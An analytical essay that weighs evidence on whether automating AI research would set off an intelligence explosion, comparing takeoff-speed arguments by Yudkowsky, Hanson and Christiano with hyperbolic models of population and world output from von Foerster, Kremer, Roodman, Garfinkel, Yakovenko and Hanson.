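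A fall in generation time would support the loop reading, although developers can also release models more often for commercial reasons. The evidence would be stronger if generation times fell as AI's share of the work rose. If generation times stopped falling, the loop reading could still be right, because each generation could still contribute more than the last.

Forecasts with a date are easier to refute than forecasts with a condition. If no AI can do everything a person can by the end of 2029, Kurzweil's forecast will have failed. Someone who predicts an explosion after AI research becomes fully automated can always say that people still do too much of the research. That forecast becomes testable only if its supporters add a deadline, for instance that progress will be ten times faster within two years of full automation.

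### Hanson and Yudkowsky on who gets the gains

Who gets the gains was central to a debate between Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson, held on a blog in 2008 and in person in 2011, and later collected in a book by the two of them. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson thought the AI revolution would be gradual, like those in farming and industry. Different people would improve different technologies over decades or centuries, and each new technology would give others something to build on, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads. Yudkowsky expected sudden change, with a single AI project improving itself far beyond everyone else.

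AISafety.info notes that Hanson and Yudkowsky both expected very fast change eventually. They disagreed about whether the feedback would run through many organizations that learn from one another, as Hanson thought, or mostly inside one project that can keep its improvements to itself, as Yudkowsky thought.

One can look for concentration by measuring the leader's advantage. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* cites a May 2026 estimate that open models are four months behind the best closed ones. Suppose a rival follows the leader's path four months behind. If capability doubles every year, the leader is always 1.26 times as capable as the rival. If growth follows the power law with p = 1.2 and the first doubling takes a year, the leader is 1.4 times as capable after three years and 6.6 times as capable after seven. A constant lag in months can therefore become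 a much larger gap in capability. Ord warns that this could produce a winner-take-all dynamic.

Whether gains concentrate in one company doesn't cleanly separate the two readings. Rapidly spreading gains would count against Yudkowsky's version of the loop but not against Hanson's account, in which many organizations take part in the feedback. A sudden leap by one company could also have a cause other than a loop. According to AISafety.info, Yudkowsky now thinks that ordinary improvement of AI by people may produce large enough leaps before recursive self-improvement has much effect.

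### Christiano's doubling test

The speed of such a change is often called takeoff speed, and people define it in different ways. According to AI Impacts, the philosopher Nick Bostrom called a takeoff fast if it took minutes to days, moderate if it took months or years, and slow if it took decades or centuries. In 2018, Christiano proposed calling takeoff slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. At 3 percent growth, output takes about 23 years to double, so even a "slow" takeoff would be far faster than current growth.

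Christiano expected a slow takeoff by this definition. His main argument was that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that would affect the world almost as much.

In his exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano made a similar argument about self-improvement. He claimed that when AI takes over the work of improving itself, progress will at first continue at about the same speed, because machines that could do the work much faster than people would have taken it over earlier.

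That claim is weaker if a few essential tasks hold back automation until the end, because research could speed up sharply once AI learned to do them. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* estimates that once AI reaches the level of expert researchers, OpenAI's computers could do the work of 2 million to 200 million of them, while leading companies employ only thousands. The estimate comes from dividing the 10 trillion or so tokens (pieces of text) that the computers can generate in a day by the roughly 500,000 that a model generates when doing up to a day's research work.

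A slow takeoff by Christiano's definition would not refute the feedback-loop reading, because hyperbolic growth, which leads to a singularity, meets that definition for any exponent p up to 3. With p = 2, for example, world output doubles between eight and four years before the singularity, and its first one-year doubling runs from two years to one year before it. The four-year doubling is therefore complete two years before the one-year doubling begins, as the definition requires.

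Output can also pass the test without a loop. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a case in which AI can substitute perfectly for people, so total output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, it rises from about 1 percent of human output to 100 percent in four years. That almost doubles the total, and ordinary growth in human output makes up the rest. The next year, AI output reaches 300 percent of human output, and the total doubles within a single year for the first time. AI output grows at a constant rate throughout, as a simple trend reading would predict. Tenfold annual growth would also be a constant rate, but the one-year doubling would then come before the four-year one. Either result of Christiano's test therefore fits either reading.

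Yudkowsky objected to measuring takeoff by world output. He expected output to keep growing at about 5 percent a year until AI abruptly ended the world, because regulation and slow adoption prevent new technology from raising output quickly. He argued that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that bureaucracy takes up most of the remaining time. If he is right, tracking world output will give no warning of the catastrophe.

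He also denied that gradual causes must have gradual effects, using the example of a nuclear chain reaction. If each neutron produces an average of 0.999 neutrons in the next generation, the reaction shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its size over 10,000 generations. If the average is slightly higher, at 1.001, the reaction grows about 22,000-fold. But how sudden this looks depends on the generation time, which is a tiny fraction of a second in a reactor. If each round of AI research took a month, 10,000 rounds would take more than 800 years, so an AI loop just above the threshold would start very slowly.

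Continuous change can also leave people little time to react. In a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson modeled takeoff from the amount of compute needed to train human-level AI. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds*, he predicted about three years between AI that could do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. Significantly superhuman AI would follow within another year. The article compares this to the slope of Mount Everest, which is continuous but steep.

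### Why a few years of data fit both curves

Even if progress has begun to accelerate, the data may not show it at first. With p = 1.2 and a first doubling that takes a year, the first three doublings take about 2.6 years, compared with three years under exponential growth. Forecasters might notice this difference if they knew the initial growth rate exactly, but they have to estimate it from the same data, and a slightly faster exponential can account for most of the difference. The table compares the p = 1.2 curve with the exponential that best fits its first four yearly values.

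| Years from the start | Growth with p = 1.2 | Best-fitting exponential |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.94 |
| 1 | 2 | 2.1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 11.7 | 10.9 |
| 5 | 183 | 56 |
| 7 | 137,000 | 287 |

The exponential doubles about every ten months and stays within 8 percent of the first four values, an error that is small compared with the uncertainty in most measures of AI ability. By the fifth year, the curve is more than three times as high as the exponential forecast, and by the seventh it is almost 500 times as high. Waiting for more data would therefore distinguish the two, but by the time the gap is that clear in year five, the singular date is less than three years away.

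A larger exponent would be easier to detect. Even then, the forecaster would have to rule out other explanations, such as faster growth in spending. A good fit to a hyperbola can't rule them out, because either feedback or inputs that happened to accelerate could produce the same curve.

### What would make a test possible

More precise measurements would not show whether growth leads to a singularity either, because they cover only a finite range of capability. Ord points out that the answer depends on how long all future gains will take, including those at levels nobody has observed. Returns to research could later become stronger or weaker than they look now.

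Rising growth rates don't settle which reading is right. Suppose an AI system's capability grew by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third, and the rate kept rising by 10 points a month. Capability would grow faster than any exponential but remain finite at every date. Someone who considered only power laws would wrongly conclude that a singularity was coming.

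Additional assumptions can make a test possible again. If progress follows a power law with a constant exponent p, an estimate of p above 1 implies a singularity and an estimate below 1 rules one out. The conclusion is only as reliable as the assumption that p stays constant. Alternatively, if engineers can show that a round of improvement will always take at least a month, no singularity is possible, whatever the returns. Ord also recommends looking at how returns change as capability rises, and at how quickly and how far developers can shorten generation times. He regards returns above the threshold over some range as limited evidence for an explosion, and returns below it as limited evidence against.

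These problems are less serious for the loop reading itself, which requires only that growth depart from the earlier curve. Whether it does so over the next few doublings depends on returns close to the current level, which researchers can try to measure. A fair test would set the expected curve, its margin of error, and the expected growth in staff and compute in advance. Progress well above that margin, without a matching rise in staff and compute, would favor the loop reading.

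People might still interpret the result differently. *When AI Builds AI*, a paper from the Georgetown University policy research center CSET, finds no consensus on whether AI progress is more likely to accelerate or plateau. It adds that new data on automation may not resolve the dispute, because the views rest on different assumptions about how AI research works. For example, someone who thinks compute for experiments is the main bottleneck could accept that AI writes nearly all the code and still expect no acceleration.

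### What the readings imply for forecasts

The simplest trend forecast for AI research extrapolates the time horizon. *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration*, a pilot study, notes that if recent trends hold, AI agents may match human researchers on months-long projects in under a decade. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* gives a more specific date, mid-2028, based on tentative extrapolations. The time horizon doubled about every seven months at first, but about every three months since 2024. Going from two-working-day tasks to three-month tasks requires five doublings, which would take almost three years at the older rate but 15 months at the newer one.

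The 2028 forecast assumes that the newer rate will continue and includes no feedback loop. According to Ord, METR's tasks take people at most 16 hours, so the forecast also goes well beyond the available measurements.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, includes the feedback in its model. Effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software, grows faster in the model as AI contributes more to research. The main milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The original model used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute this would take. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Eli Lifland moved his by a similar amount.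 The group's next update made the timelines slightly shorter.

The trend and loop forecasts give similar dates for their respective milestones, so an Automated Coder in 2028 would not show which approach is right. They differ much more about what happens afterwards. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* works through a case in which AI does all the research. The first doubling of software efficiency takes 4.5 months, about as long as it takes now, and each later doubling takes about 76 percent as long as the one before. After 17 months, progress is more than ten times as fast as at the start, and efficiency has risen about 500-fold, compared with about 14-fold if the doubling time had stayed constant.

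That calculation assumes that neither compute nor data becomes a bottleneck. It also uses an average of estimates from three areas of AI research, which implies that doubling the number of researchers more than doubles the speed of progress. This is surprising because researchers usually duplicate some of one another's work, and it makes the projected acceleration less credible.

### What developers would have to disclose

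Much of the evidence that could separate the readings is inside AI companies, which use their newest systems internally before releasing them. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Jack Clark of Anthropic and others make this point in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*. They want policymakers to consider requiring companies to report standard indicators to governments and outside auditors. The table matches the relevant indicators to the predictions.

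| What companies would report | Prediction it would test | Result that would favor the loop reading |
|---|---|---|
| How research spending divides among people, compute for experiments and compute for running AI researchers | Progress outruns growth in human researchers and compute | Progress holds or speeds up while growth in staff and total compute slows |
| The pace of progress, such as gains in algorithmic efficiency | Growth leaves its earlier curve | Gains exceed a forecast made in advance, including its margin of error |
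| The share of research contributions that AI produces | Speed depends on the level of AI, and full automation is the condition for an explosion | Progress speeds up as the share rises |
| How far compute, data and hard-to-automate tasks limit research | Feedback is strong enough to change the curve | The limits ease as AI improves |
| How far training runs and experiments limit research | Generation time falls | Each round takes less time |

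The list includes no direct measure of how gains spread among companies, though standard reports from several companies would make comparison easier. It does cover oversight of internal AI systems and incidents involving them. That information matters for safety but would do little to distinguish the trend reading from the loop reading.

The share of work that AI does is easy to misread because the work left to people limits the overall speed. A steady rise in automation could have little effect for years, then a large effect as the last tasks are automated. Anthropic reported that the share of its research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 percent to 26 percent between March and August 2026. Even if AI did that 26 percent instantly, the whole process would be only about 1.35 times as fast.

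The division of spending is harder to interpret but is more direct evidence of why progress sped up. Without it, outsiders can't tell whether AI got better at research or the company bought more chips to run it. Companies would also need to agree on what counts as a research contribution and how to measure software progress. Hinton, Bengio and their co-authors acknowledge that even the onset of an intelligence explosion has no precise definition yet.

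Ord suggests requiring leading companies to report their generation times, especially for initial training and for later training on tasks with checkable answers. Initial training can currently take three months or more. Companies could measure generation times without first agreeing on a scale for intelligence, though these times would not show how much each round improves AI.

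## Population and world output over ten thousand years

Data on AI research cover only a few years, but estimates of world population and output go back more than ten thousand years. Several researchers have found that these estimates follow a hyperbolic curve, which goes to infinity at a date in this century. If they are right, the acceleration began long ago, and a singularity would continue the long-run trend instead of breaking it. They propose a feedback loop in which a larger population produces more ideas, and the resulting better technology supports a larger population.

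### The doomsday equation

The best-known curve of this kind comes from *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960), which argues that the growth rate of the human population could rise as the population gets larger. Biologists usually assume the opposite, because members of a population compete for food and space. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply quickly and then level off. But people can communicate and so form coalitions. If everyone is closely enough linked, humanity is in effect a single player in a game against nature, and each extra member may make it stronger.

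To test this, they collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to the 1950s. The best fit was:

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the population and t is the year. The curve typically differed from the data by about 7 percent. The growth exponent p is almost exactly 2, so doubling the population doubles its percentage growth rate, and each doubling takes about half of the time left before the singular date. That date, 2026.87, falls on Friday, 13 November, which is also von Foerster's birthday, as Yakovenko (2025) notes in *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO2 Emissions*. The exact day was a joke, since the margin of error was 5.5 years either way.

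| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1900 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.1 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| July 2026 | about 480 | 8.3 |

For more than thirty years after the formula's publication, the world had more people than it predicted. According to UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026), the historian Alan MacEachern found that the formula did better than most demographers in the 1970s and 1980s. Umpleby's *Papers on World Population* lists his 1987 update, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule".

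By then growth had already fallen below the rate the formula requires, which is 1.5 percent a year in 1960, 2.1 percent in 1980 and 3.7 percent in 2000. Actual growth was about 2 percent in the 1960s and 1.8 percent in the 1980s, and DataReportal's *Digital 2026* (2025) puts it at roughly 1.2 percent at the start of the 2000s. Growth therefore dropped below the required rate in the late 1970s, but the population itself did not fall below the formula's prediction until the mid-1990s. *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* (Willms, 2010) added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the model.

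The world had about 8.3 billion people on 13 November 2026. Statistics Times' *World population* (2026) gives the United Nations projection as 8.30 billion on 1 July, growing by 0.83 percent a year, which implies 8.33 billion by 13 November. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a slightly lower estimate of 8.2 billion in July.

The forecast missed by far more than its stated margin of 5.5 years because that margin covered only the uncertainty in estimating the date from the data. It assumed that the rule would continue to hold and didn't allow for people having fewer children. Von Foerster and colleagues had stated this assumption openly, and they wanted people to make it false by roughly halving the birth rate. According to IBTimes UK's *Another Doomsday?* (2026), the global birth rate is now slightly less than half what it was in 1960.

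The formula also fails if one extends it far enough into the past. As von Foerster and colleagues pointed out, it dates the first human to about 200 billion years ago, but the universe is much younger than that. So the formula describes at most a limited stretch of history.

### More people, more ideas, more food

Von Foerster and colleagues had no economic explanation for their equation. The economist Michael Kremer supplied one in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two older ideas. The first is that any number of people can use an invention once someone has made it. If everyone has the same chance of inventing something, a population twice as large produces twice as many inventions for everyone to use. The second is Thomas Malthus's claim that population grows until income per person falls back to the level at which births equal deaths.

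In Kremer's simplest model, the steps are as follows:

1. Output is AN^α, where A is technology and N is population. The amount of land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less than the one before.
2. Income per person always returns to the same level, so population is proportional to A^(1/(1−α)).
3. Technology grows at the rate gN, where g is each person's research productivity.
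4. Population therefore grows at the rate gN/(1−α).

If land accounts for a third of output, 1 − α is one-third, and a 1 percent improvement in technology eventually supports 3 percent more people. Step 4 makes the growth rate proportional to population, which is von Foerster's equation with p equal to 2. Kremer also considered what happens if ideas get harder to find. If each invention adds a fixed amount to technology instead of a fixed percentage, p falls to about 1.67, which still produces a singularity.

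Kremer tested the model on estimates of world population from 1 million BC to 1990. The dates divide that time into 37 periods. He regressed the average growth rate in each period on the population at its start and got, in percent a year and billions of people:

growth rate = 0.524 × population

The standard error of the coefficient was 0.026, the intercept was close to zero, and population accounted for 92 percent of the variation in growth rates. Three other sets of population estimates also gave clearly positive coefficients, between about 0.5 and 0.8. Extending the line from the 5.3 billion people alive in 1990 makes population infinite in about 2026, the same year as before. Kremer did not make that forecast; he expected higher incomes to reduce births, and growth in the 1970s and 1980s was already below the line.

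A regression of this kind gives most weight to the periods with the largest populations, which are all recent. In the 27 periods before 1850, population was always below 1 billion and growth below 0.6 percent a year, so these points form a small cluster in one corner of the graph. The other ten periods are spread over the rest of the graph and largely determine the slope. The fitted line would be almost the same if growth had been constant for most of the time before 1850.

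Kremer's early figures are far from the line relative to their size. For 1000 BC, with 50 million people, the line gives growth of about 0.025 percent a year, but his figure is 0.139 percent. For the years 200 to 400, the line gives 0.1 percent, but his figure is zero. These gaps barely affect the overall fit because they are tiny in absolute terms. Kremer argued that the regression should use absolute errors, which is reasonable if the aim is to estimate one coefficient for all of history. But a fit based on absolute errors gives little help in deciding whether the same rule held in 1000 BC and in 1950.

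He also tested whether the relation changed over time. When he gave longer periods more weight, as he thought he should, it looked stable over the whole million years. Without those weights, he found signs of a break around 200 BC and, in some versions, another around 1800.

### Regions isolated by the sea

Kremer's second test compares technology across long-isolated regions instead of using modern growth rates. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges between several parts of the world and nearly ended contact between them. If more people produce more ideas, the regions with the most land, and so the most people at the start, should have developed the most technology by the time Columbus reconnected them.

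| Region | Land area (million km²) | Population around 1500 | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 million | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38 | 14 million | 0.36 |
| Mainland Australia | 7.7 | 200,000 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 1,200 to 5,000 | 0.018 to 0.074 |

In 1500, the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia and Tasmania ranked in that order by both technology and land area. The Americas had farming, cities and elaborate calendars, while mainland Australia had hunters and gatherers. Tasmania lacked even Australian technologies such as the boomerang and the spear-thrower, and its people had lost the ability to make bone tools. On Flinders Island, which covers only about 680 square kilometers, the last inhabitants died out some 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off.

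If technology had nothing to do with initial population, the four inhabited regions would appear in this order only 1 time in 24. Including Flinders Island lowers the chance to 1 in 120. But large regions also tend to have more kinds of climate and more species that people can domesticate, so land area might have helped even if the number of inventors had not mattered.

The model predicted the ranking of the regions better than their population densities. Kremer set research productivity to match the population density of the Old World. The model then predicted 0.056 people per square kilometer in the Americas, about a sixth of his estimate for 1500. It also needed population to affect growth about six times as strongly as in the regression. Kremer suggested several reasons for the mismatch, including differences in land quality and an underestimate of the population in 10,000 BC. The comparison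 is good evidence that small, isolated populations develop technology more slowly, but it does not show that the growth exponent is 2.

Separate evidence supports the Malthusian half of the mechanism. Ashraf and Galor (2011), in *Dynamics and Stagnation in the Malthusian Epoch*, compared countries before industrialization and found that better land and technology had led to denser populations but not to significantly higher incomes. Economic growth at that time therefore mostly increased the population, as the feedback requires.

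### Random shocks and world output

Von Foerster's curve does not account for random shocks. A plague that kills a third of Europe appears only as a gap between the curve and the data, and does not change the curve's later path. In a real feedback process, the plague would also reduce the number of inventors and so slow growth for centuries.

David Roodman, who worked at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, built a model that includes such effects. Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, studied world output instead of population. In rough form, his equation is:

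growth rate of y = s·y^B + δ + random shock

Here y is world output, s sets the pace of growth, and δ allows for steady losses or gains such as depreciation. B measures how strongly growth depends on the size of the economy, and the growth exponent p is 1 + B. At every instant a new shock changes y, and this affects all later growth. The equation therefore describes a range of possible histories, including ones in which an epidemic or a change in climate delays the invention of the wheel by a thousand years.

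For any starting level of output, the model gives the probability of each level at a later date. Roodman looked for the parameter values that made the recorded history since 10,000 BC most probable. His preferred estimate of B was 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05. This makes p about 1.55, a weaker feedback than in the population equation.

Starting from output in 2019, the model gives a median date of 2047 for the explosion and a probability of about 10⁻⁶⁹ that it never happens. Like von Foerster's margin of error, this probability has the weakness of assuming that the equation holds forever. Roodman thinks the result could mean that output will rise greatly, most plausibly because of AI, or that the economy will collapse after using up natural resources. He concludes more broadly that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of steady growth suggest.

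When Roodman fitted the model to data up to 1700, it gave output only about a 0.1 probability of reaching its actual 1820 level. So the start of the industrial revolution was unexpectedly fast, though not wildly improbable. Roodman adds that the stable growth of recent decades is also hard for the model to reproduce. With B at 0.55, each doubling of output should raise the growth rate by almost half, but world output doubled between 2000 and 2019 without any such rise.

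The recent slow growth matters for the singularity date because the model calculates how fast the economy should be growing from its size alone. In the simple hyperbolic equation without shocks, a singularity 28 years away with p at 1.55 implies that output is already growing by about 6.5 percent a year. Actual growth from 2000 to 2019 averaged 3.7 percent. Using that rate in the same equation moves the date from 2047 to about 2069.

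Most of the historical figures fell between the 40th and 60th percentiles of the model's predictions. This fit is too close, because only about a fifth of the figures should fall in that range if the model has the right amount of randomness. History seems to have been less random than in the model. One possible reason is that much of the record consists of smoothed estimates.

### How the ancient figures were made

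Nobody counted the world's population before modern times. Kremer took his figures for 10,000 BC to 1900 from an atlas by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones, and his three earlier figures from the ecologist Edward Deevey. The atlas relies on sources such as Roman and Chinese censuses for the years after 200 BC, and on archaeology and anthropology for earlier years.

Some of the early figures look as if the atlas's compilers calculated them from a rule. From 4000 BC to 1000 BC the atlas gives populations of 7, 14, 27 and 50 million, close to one doubling every thousand years. If the compilers assumed steady growth between a few guesses, the data can't show whether growth was steady. Kremer recognized that the compilers might have had a model in mind, but he replied that it appeared to be one of sudden growth after major inventions followed by a plateau, which would work against his result.

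The figure for the year 1 is particularly important for comparing growth rates in the long periods before and after it. The demographer John Durand gave a range with a midpoint of 300 million, far above the atlas's 170 million. The table shows how three estimates for that year affect the growth rates, assuming 4 million people in 10,000 BC.

| Source | Population in year 1 | Annual growth, 10,000 BC to year 1 | Annual growth afterwards |
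|---|---|---|---|
| Deevey | 133 million | 0.035% | 0.086% (to 1650) |
| McEvedy and Jones | 170 million | 0.037% | 0.061% (to 1500) |
| Durand | 300 million | 0.043% | 0.035% (to 1500) |

The growth rate more than doubled after the year 1 if Deevey's figure is used, but fell if Durand's is used. Whether growth appears to have accelerated between the spread of farming and the early modern period therefore depends on one uncertain number. Von Foerster's formula gives 95 million for the year 1, lower than any of the three estimates, so its 7 percent fit also depends on which early estimates one accepts.

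Figures for world output are even less direct, because output is population multiplied by income per person, and there are no income records for most of history. DeLong (1998), in *Estimating World GDP*, took Kremer's population figures and tried two ways of estimating income before 1820. One assumed constant incomes in Asia and Africa from 1500 to 1820 and constant growth rates elsewhere. The other inferred income from the population growth rate. Hanson (2000) explains that this second method, which DeLong applied to a million years, relies on a relation that seems to hold for the low incomes observed from about 1850 to 1950.

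AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* finds that growth in DeLong's series rises roughly in line with the size of the world economy. But if population growth determines the estimate of income, any acceleration in the population figures will also appear in the output figures. The series therefore adds little independent support for Kremer's result for the ancient world.

### Garfinkel's reanalysis

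In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, Garfinkel (2020) asked whether growth had risen in proportion to the size of the economy from the start of farming until the twentieth century. He examined these data along with several archaeological datasets that he believed economists had not used before, and found very little support for the claim. Growth clearly increased in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but he thought a single transition explained this at least as well as a long hyperbolic trend.

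As far as Garfinkel could tell, Kremer's estimates for 10,000 BC to 400 BC came from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. In a regression on population data up to 1700, Garfinkel let the growth rate vary with a power of population, whose exponent plays the same role as B in Roodman's equation. The confidence interval for the exponent ran from about −0.2 to 0.5, which excludes Kremer's value of 1 but includes zero, the value for exponential growth. Garfinkel put little weight even on this result because the data were so poor.

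He also questioned Kremer's mechanism. Early farming societies grew partly by clearing more land, keeping more animals and adopting crops from elsewhere, none of which requires new inventions. When he used more recent data to estimate one of the model's main parameters, the model no longer necessarily predicted hyperbolic growth.

Some of the archaeological datasets make rough population estimates by counting how many radiocarbon-dated remains survive from each period. In several regions, these counts rise quickly over an isolated period, which archaeologists usually link to the start of intensive farming. But people who settle and farm also leave different kinds of remains, so the count could change faster than the population. Garfinkel gave about a one in three chance that the radiocarbon data were useless for deciding between the two explanations.

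Christiano, the AI researcher who proposed the doubling test for slow takeoff, agreed that the figures for the years 1 to 1500 were very unreliable, and he used a calculation to show why this matters. Suppose population grew fivefold between the years 0 and 1700. At that rate, it would have grown 13,000-fold over the previous 10,000 years, far more than anyone believes, so growth must have sped up. But if the early figure is wrong and population only doubled by 1500, the same calculation gives about 100-fold growth, which is close enough to the estimates that growth could have been constant.

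Christiano still favored continuous acceleration with a lot of random variation, because growth clearly accelerated after 1500, the period with the best data, and a theory with separate growth rates for foraging, farming and industry needs more parameters to fit the same record. Garfinkel thought the period after 1500 couldn't settle the matter, because growth would also rise during a transition lasting a few centuries. The period also began unusually, with crops such as potatoes and corn spreading from the Americas to the Old World, where they fed much larger populations.

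Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly tested the wrong value. He is right that growth reaches a singularity whenever B is above zero, so rejecting a B of 1 does not rule out a singularity. Garfinkel's interval allows for fairly strong feedback, but it also allows for none, so his data up to 1700 leave Roodman's more general claim open too.

Garfinkel and Roodman also disagreed about what Kremer's regression shows. Garfinkel thought it showed only that growth had increased over time. Roodman answered that Kremer had checked his errors, and that a curve of the wrong shape would leave long runs of errors on the same side. However, the Durbin–Watson statistic, which is usually used to detect such runs, was only 1.10 in Kremer's main regression, compared with about 2 when errors are independent. Kremer suggested that a break around 200 BC might be the cause, which would mean that one equation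 does not quite fit the whole period.

### Hyperbolic growth from 1700

In the 2025 paper, the physicist Victor Yakovenko let the equation change over time. He used newer compilations of population estimates from 10,000 BC to 2023, and plotted the inverse of population, 1/N, against the date. If growth is hyperbolic with p equal to 2, this graph is a straight line that reaches zero at the singular date. On an ordinary graph of population, a hyperbola is hard to tell from other steep curves.

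Yakovenko found four stages:

- From 10,000 to 3000 BC, growth was roughly exponential, and population doubled about every 1,900 years.
- From 3000 BC to about 1700, growth rose slowly with population. Had this continued, the singular date would have been the year 3130, and there would be about 0.8 billion people today.
- From about 1700 to 2000, growth was much faster and soon became hyperbolic, with a singular date of 2030.
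- After 2000, population fell away from the hyperbola.

He used the same equation for the second and third stages, dN/dt = N/T + N²/C, with different constants. The N² term represents the feedback in which people add to knowledge and knowledge helps population grow. The speed of population growth implied by the two fits roughly quadruples around 1693. So even if the same kind of feedback existed before and after that date, something else changed its strength, and a forecaster extrapolating the curve in 1600 would have been wrong by more than a thousand years.

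Yakovenko attributes the change to the start of the industrial revolution and the heavy use of fossil fuels, citing the close match between population and atmospheric carbon dioxide from 1700 to 2000. But the timing fits this explanation poorly because, as Garfinkel remarked in the earlier discussion, coal did not matter much until the nineteenth century, whereas population growth had picked up well before then.

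The older part of Yakovenko's data has the same problem as Kremer's. His figures up to 1799 come from a historical reconstruction, and their steady exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 BC would also appear if researchers had filled the gaps between a few estimates with a constant growth rate. The evidence for hyperbolic growth from 1700 is better, but this period covers only three centuries, compared with the two thousand years that von Foerster and colleagues claimed.

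Yakovenko's forecast already looks doubtful. His modified hyperbola has population peaking at 8.23 billion in 2030 and implies growth of about 0.4 percent a year in 2026, about half the United Nations figure of 0.83 percent. The United Nations (2024) expects a peak of around 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. Yakovenko warned that his fit applies to World Bank data, which run slightly lower, but that difference is too small to explain a gap of two billion people. A year earlier, in *The Mathematics of Population Growth*, Yakovenko (2024) had put the singular date at 2026 instead of 2030, so the date also shifts with small changes to the data and fitting.

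### What the series say about the growth exponent

The estimates of the growth exponent disagree, and they depend heavily on the period and the quantity that each researcher chose.

| Researchers | Data | Growth exponent p |
|---|---|---|
| Von Foerster and colleagues | Population, year 1 to the 1950s | 2.0 |
| Kremer | Population, 1 million BC to 1960 or 1980 | 1.9 to 2.4 |
| Roodman | World output, 10,000 BC to 2019 | about 1.55 |
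| Garfinkel | Population up to 1700 | 0.8 to 1.5 |

The first three ranges are well above 1, but all three use data from the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, when growth rose fastest. Only Garfinkel's range excludes that period, and it extends below 1. The premodern data alone are therefore compatible with singular growth, exponential growth or something slower.

Even with modern data, the exponent and the singular date are hard to estimate separately. Yakovenko describes an analysis of population up to 2000 by the physicists Anders Johansen and Didier Sornette, who tried singular dates of 2030, 2040 and 2050. Each date gave a decent fit with a slightly different exponent p, between about 1.9 and 2.1. The mechanism doesn't determine the shape of the curve either. The economist Ronald Lee linked population and technology in a similar way in 1988, and according to Roodman his equations produce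 double exponentials, which never reach a singularity.

The case for some feedback through population is considerably stronger than the case for any of these curves. Population grew by less than 0.001 percent a year before 10,000 BC, by around 0.04 percent a year over the next ten thousand years, and by 2 percent a year in the 1960s. An increase that large would remain even if the ancient figures were off by a factor of two. The isolated regions and the premodern income data also support separate steps of Kremer's mechanism. But feedback could be only one of several causes of the acceleration, alongside new crops, fossil fuels and better institutions.

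The mechanism also depended on higher output leading to more people, but richer societies now have fewer children. In the models that Roodman's colleague Tom Davidson finds most plausible in *Some thoughts on David Roodman's model of economic growth*, ideas get harder to find, and growth accelerates only if higher output increases the population. Those models are consistent with both the acceleration in the distant past and the lack of further acceleration since about 1880. On that view, a forecaster who extends the hyperbola into this century has to explain how extra output will now lead to extra researchers.

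## Smooth acceleration or a few jumps between growth rates

The same history can also be explained as a series of exponential periods rather than a single hyperbola. In this account, the economy grew at one rate under foraging and another under farming, and each of these very long periods ended with a much shorter transition to a far higher rate. In the economist Robin Hanson's model of this pattern, another such jump could cut the world economy's doubling time from about 15 years to a few weeks.

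### Hanson's growth modes

*Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson 1998, last revised in 2000) fits curves to 54 estimates of world output since 2 million BC, most of them from DeLong's series. For the period before 10,000 BC, Hanson substitutes newer population estimates of about 10,000 people around 2 million BC and half a million around 750,000 BC.

His simplest model adds several exponential terms:

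Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + ...

Here Y is world output, each T is the doubling time of one growth mode, and each c is that mode's size at t = 0. A slow mode can dominate for a very long time while a faster one is still too small to notice. Eventually the faster mode overtakes it, and total growth speeds up. The best fit had four terms, with doubling times of 230,000, 860, 58 and 15 years. Hanson identified three of them with foraging, farming and industry but found no natural meaning for the 58-year term, which seemed to be there only because the Industrial Revolution was more gradual than a simple sum allows.

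Hanson therefore preferred a formula that combines an old mode x and a new mode y as (x^a + y^a)^(1/a). Setting a to 1 gives the simple sum. A larger a makes the transition sharper, and a smaller one makes it more gradual. With this formula, three modes were enough. He added the growth of animal brains as a possible earlier mode, although brain growth does not measure economic output.

| Mode | Doubling time | Date it became dominant | Speed relative to the previous mode |
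|---|---|---|---|
| Largest animal brains | 34 million years | 550 million BC | not known |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | about 250 times |
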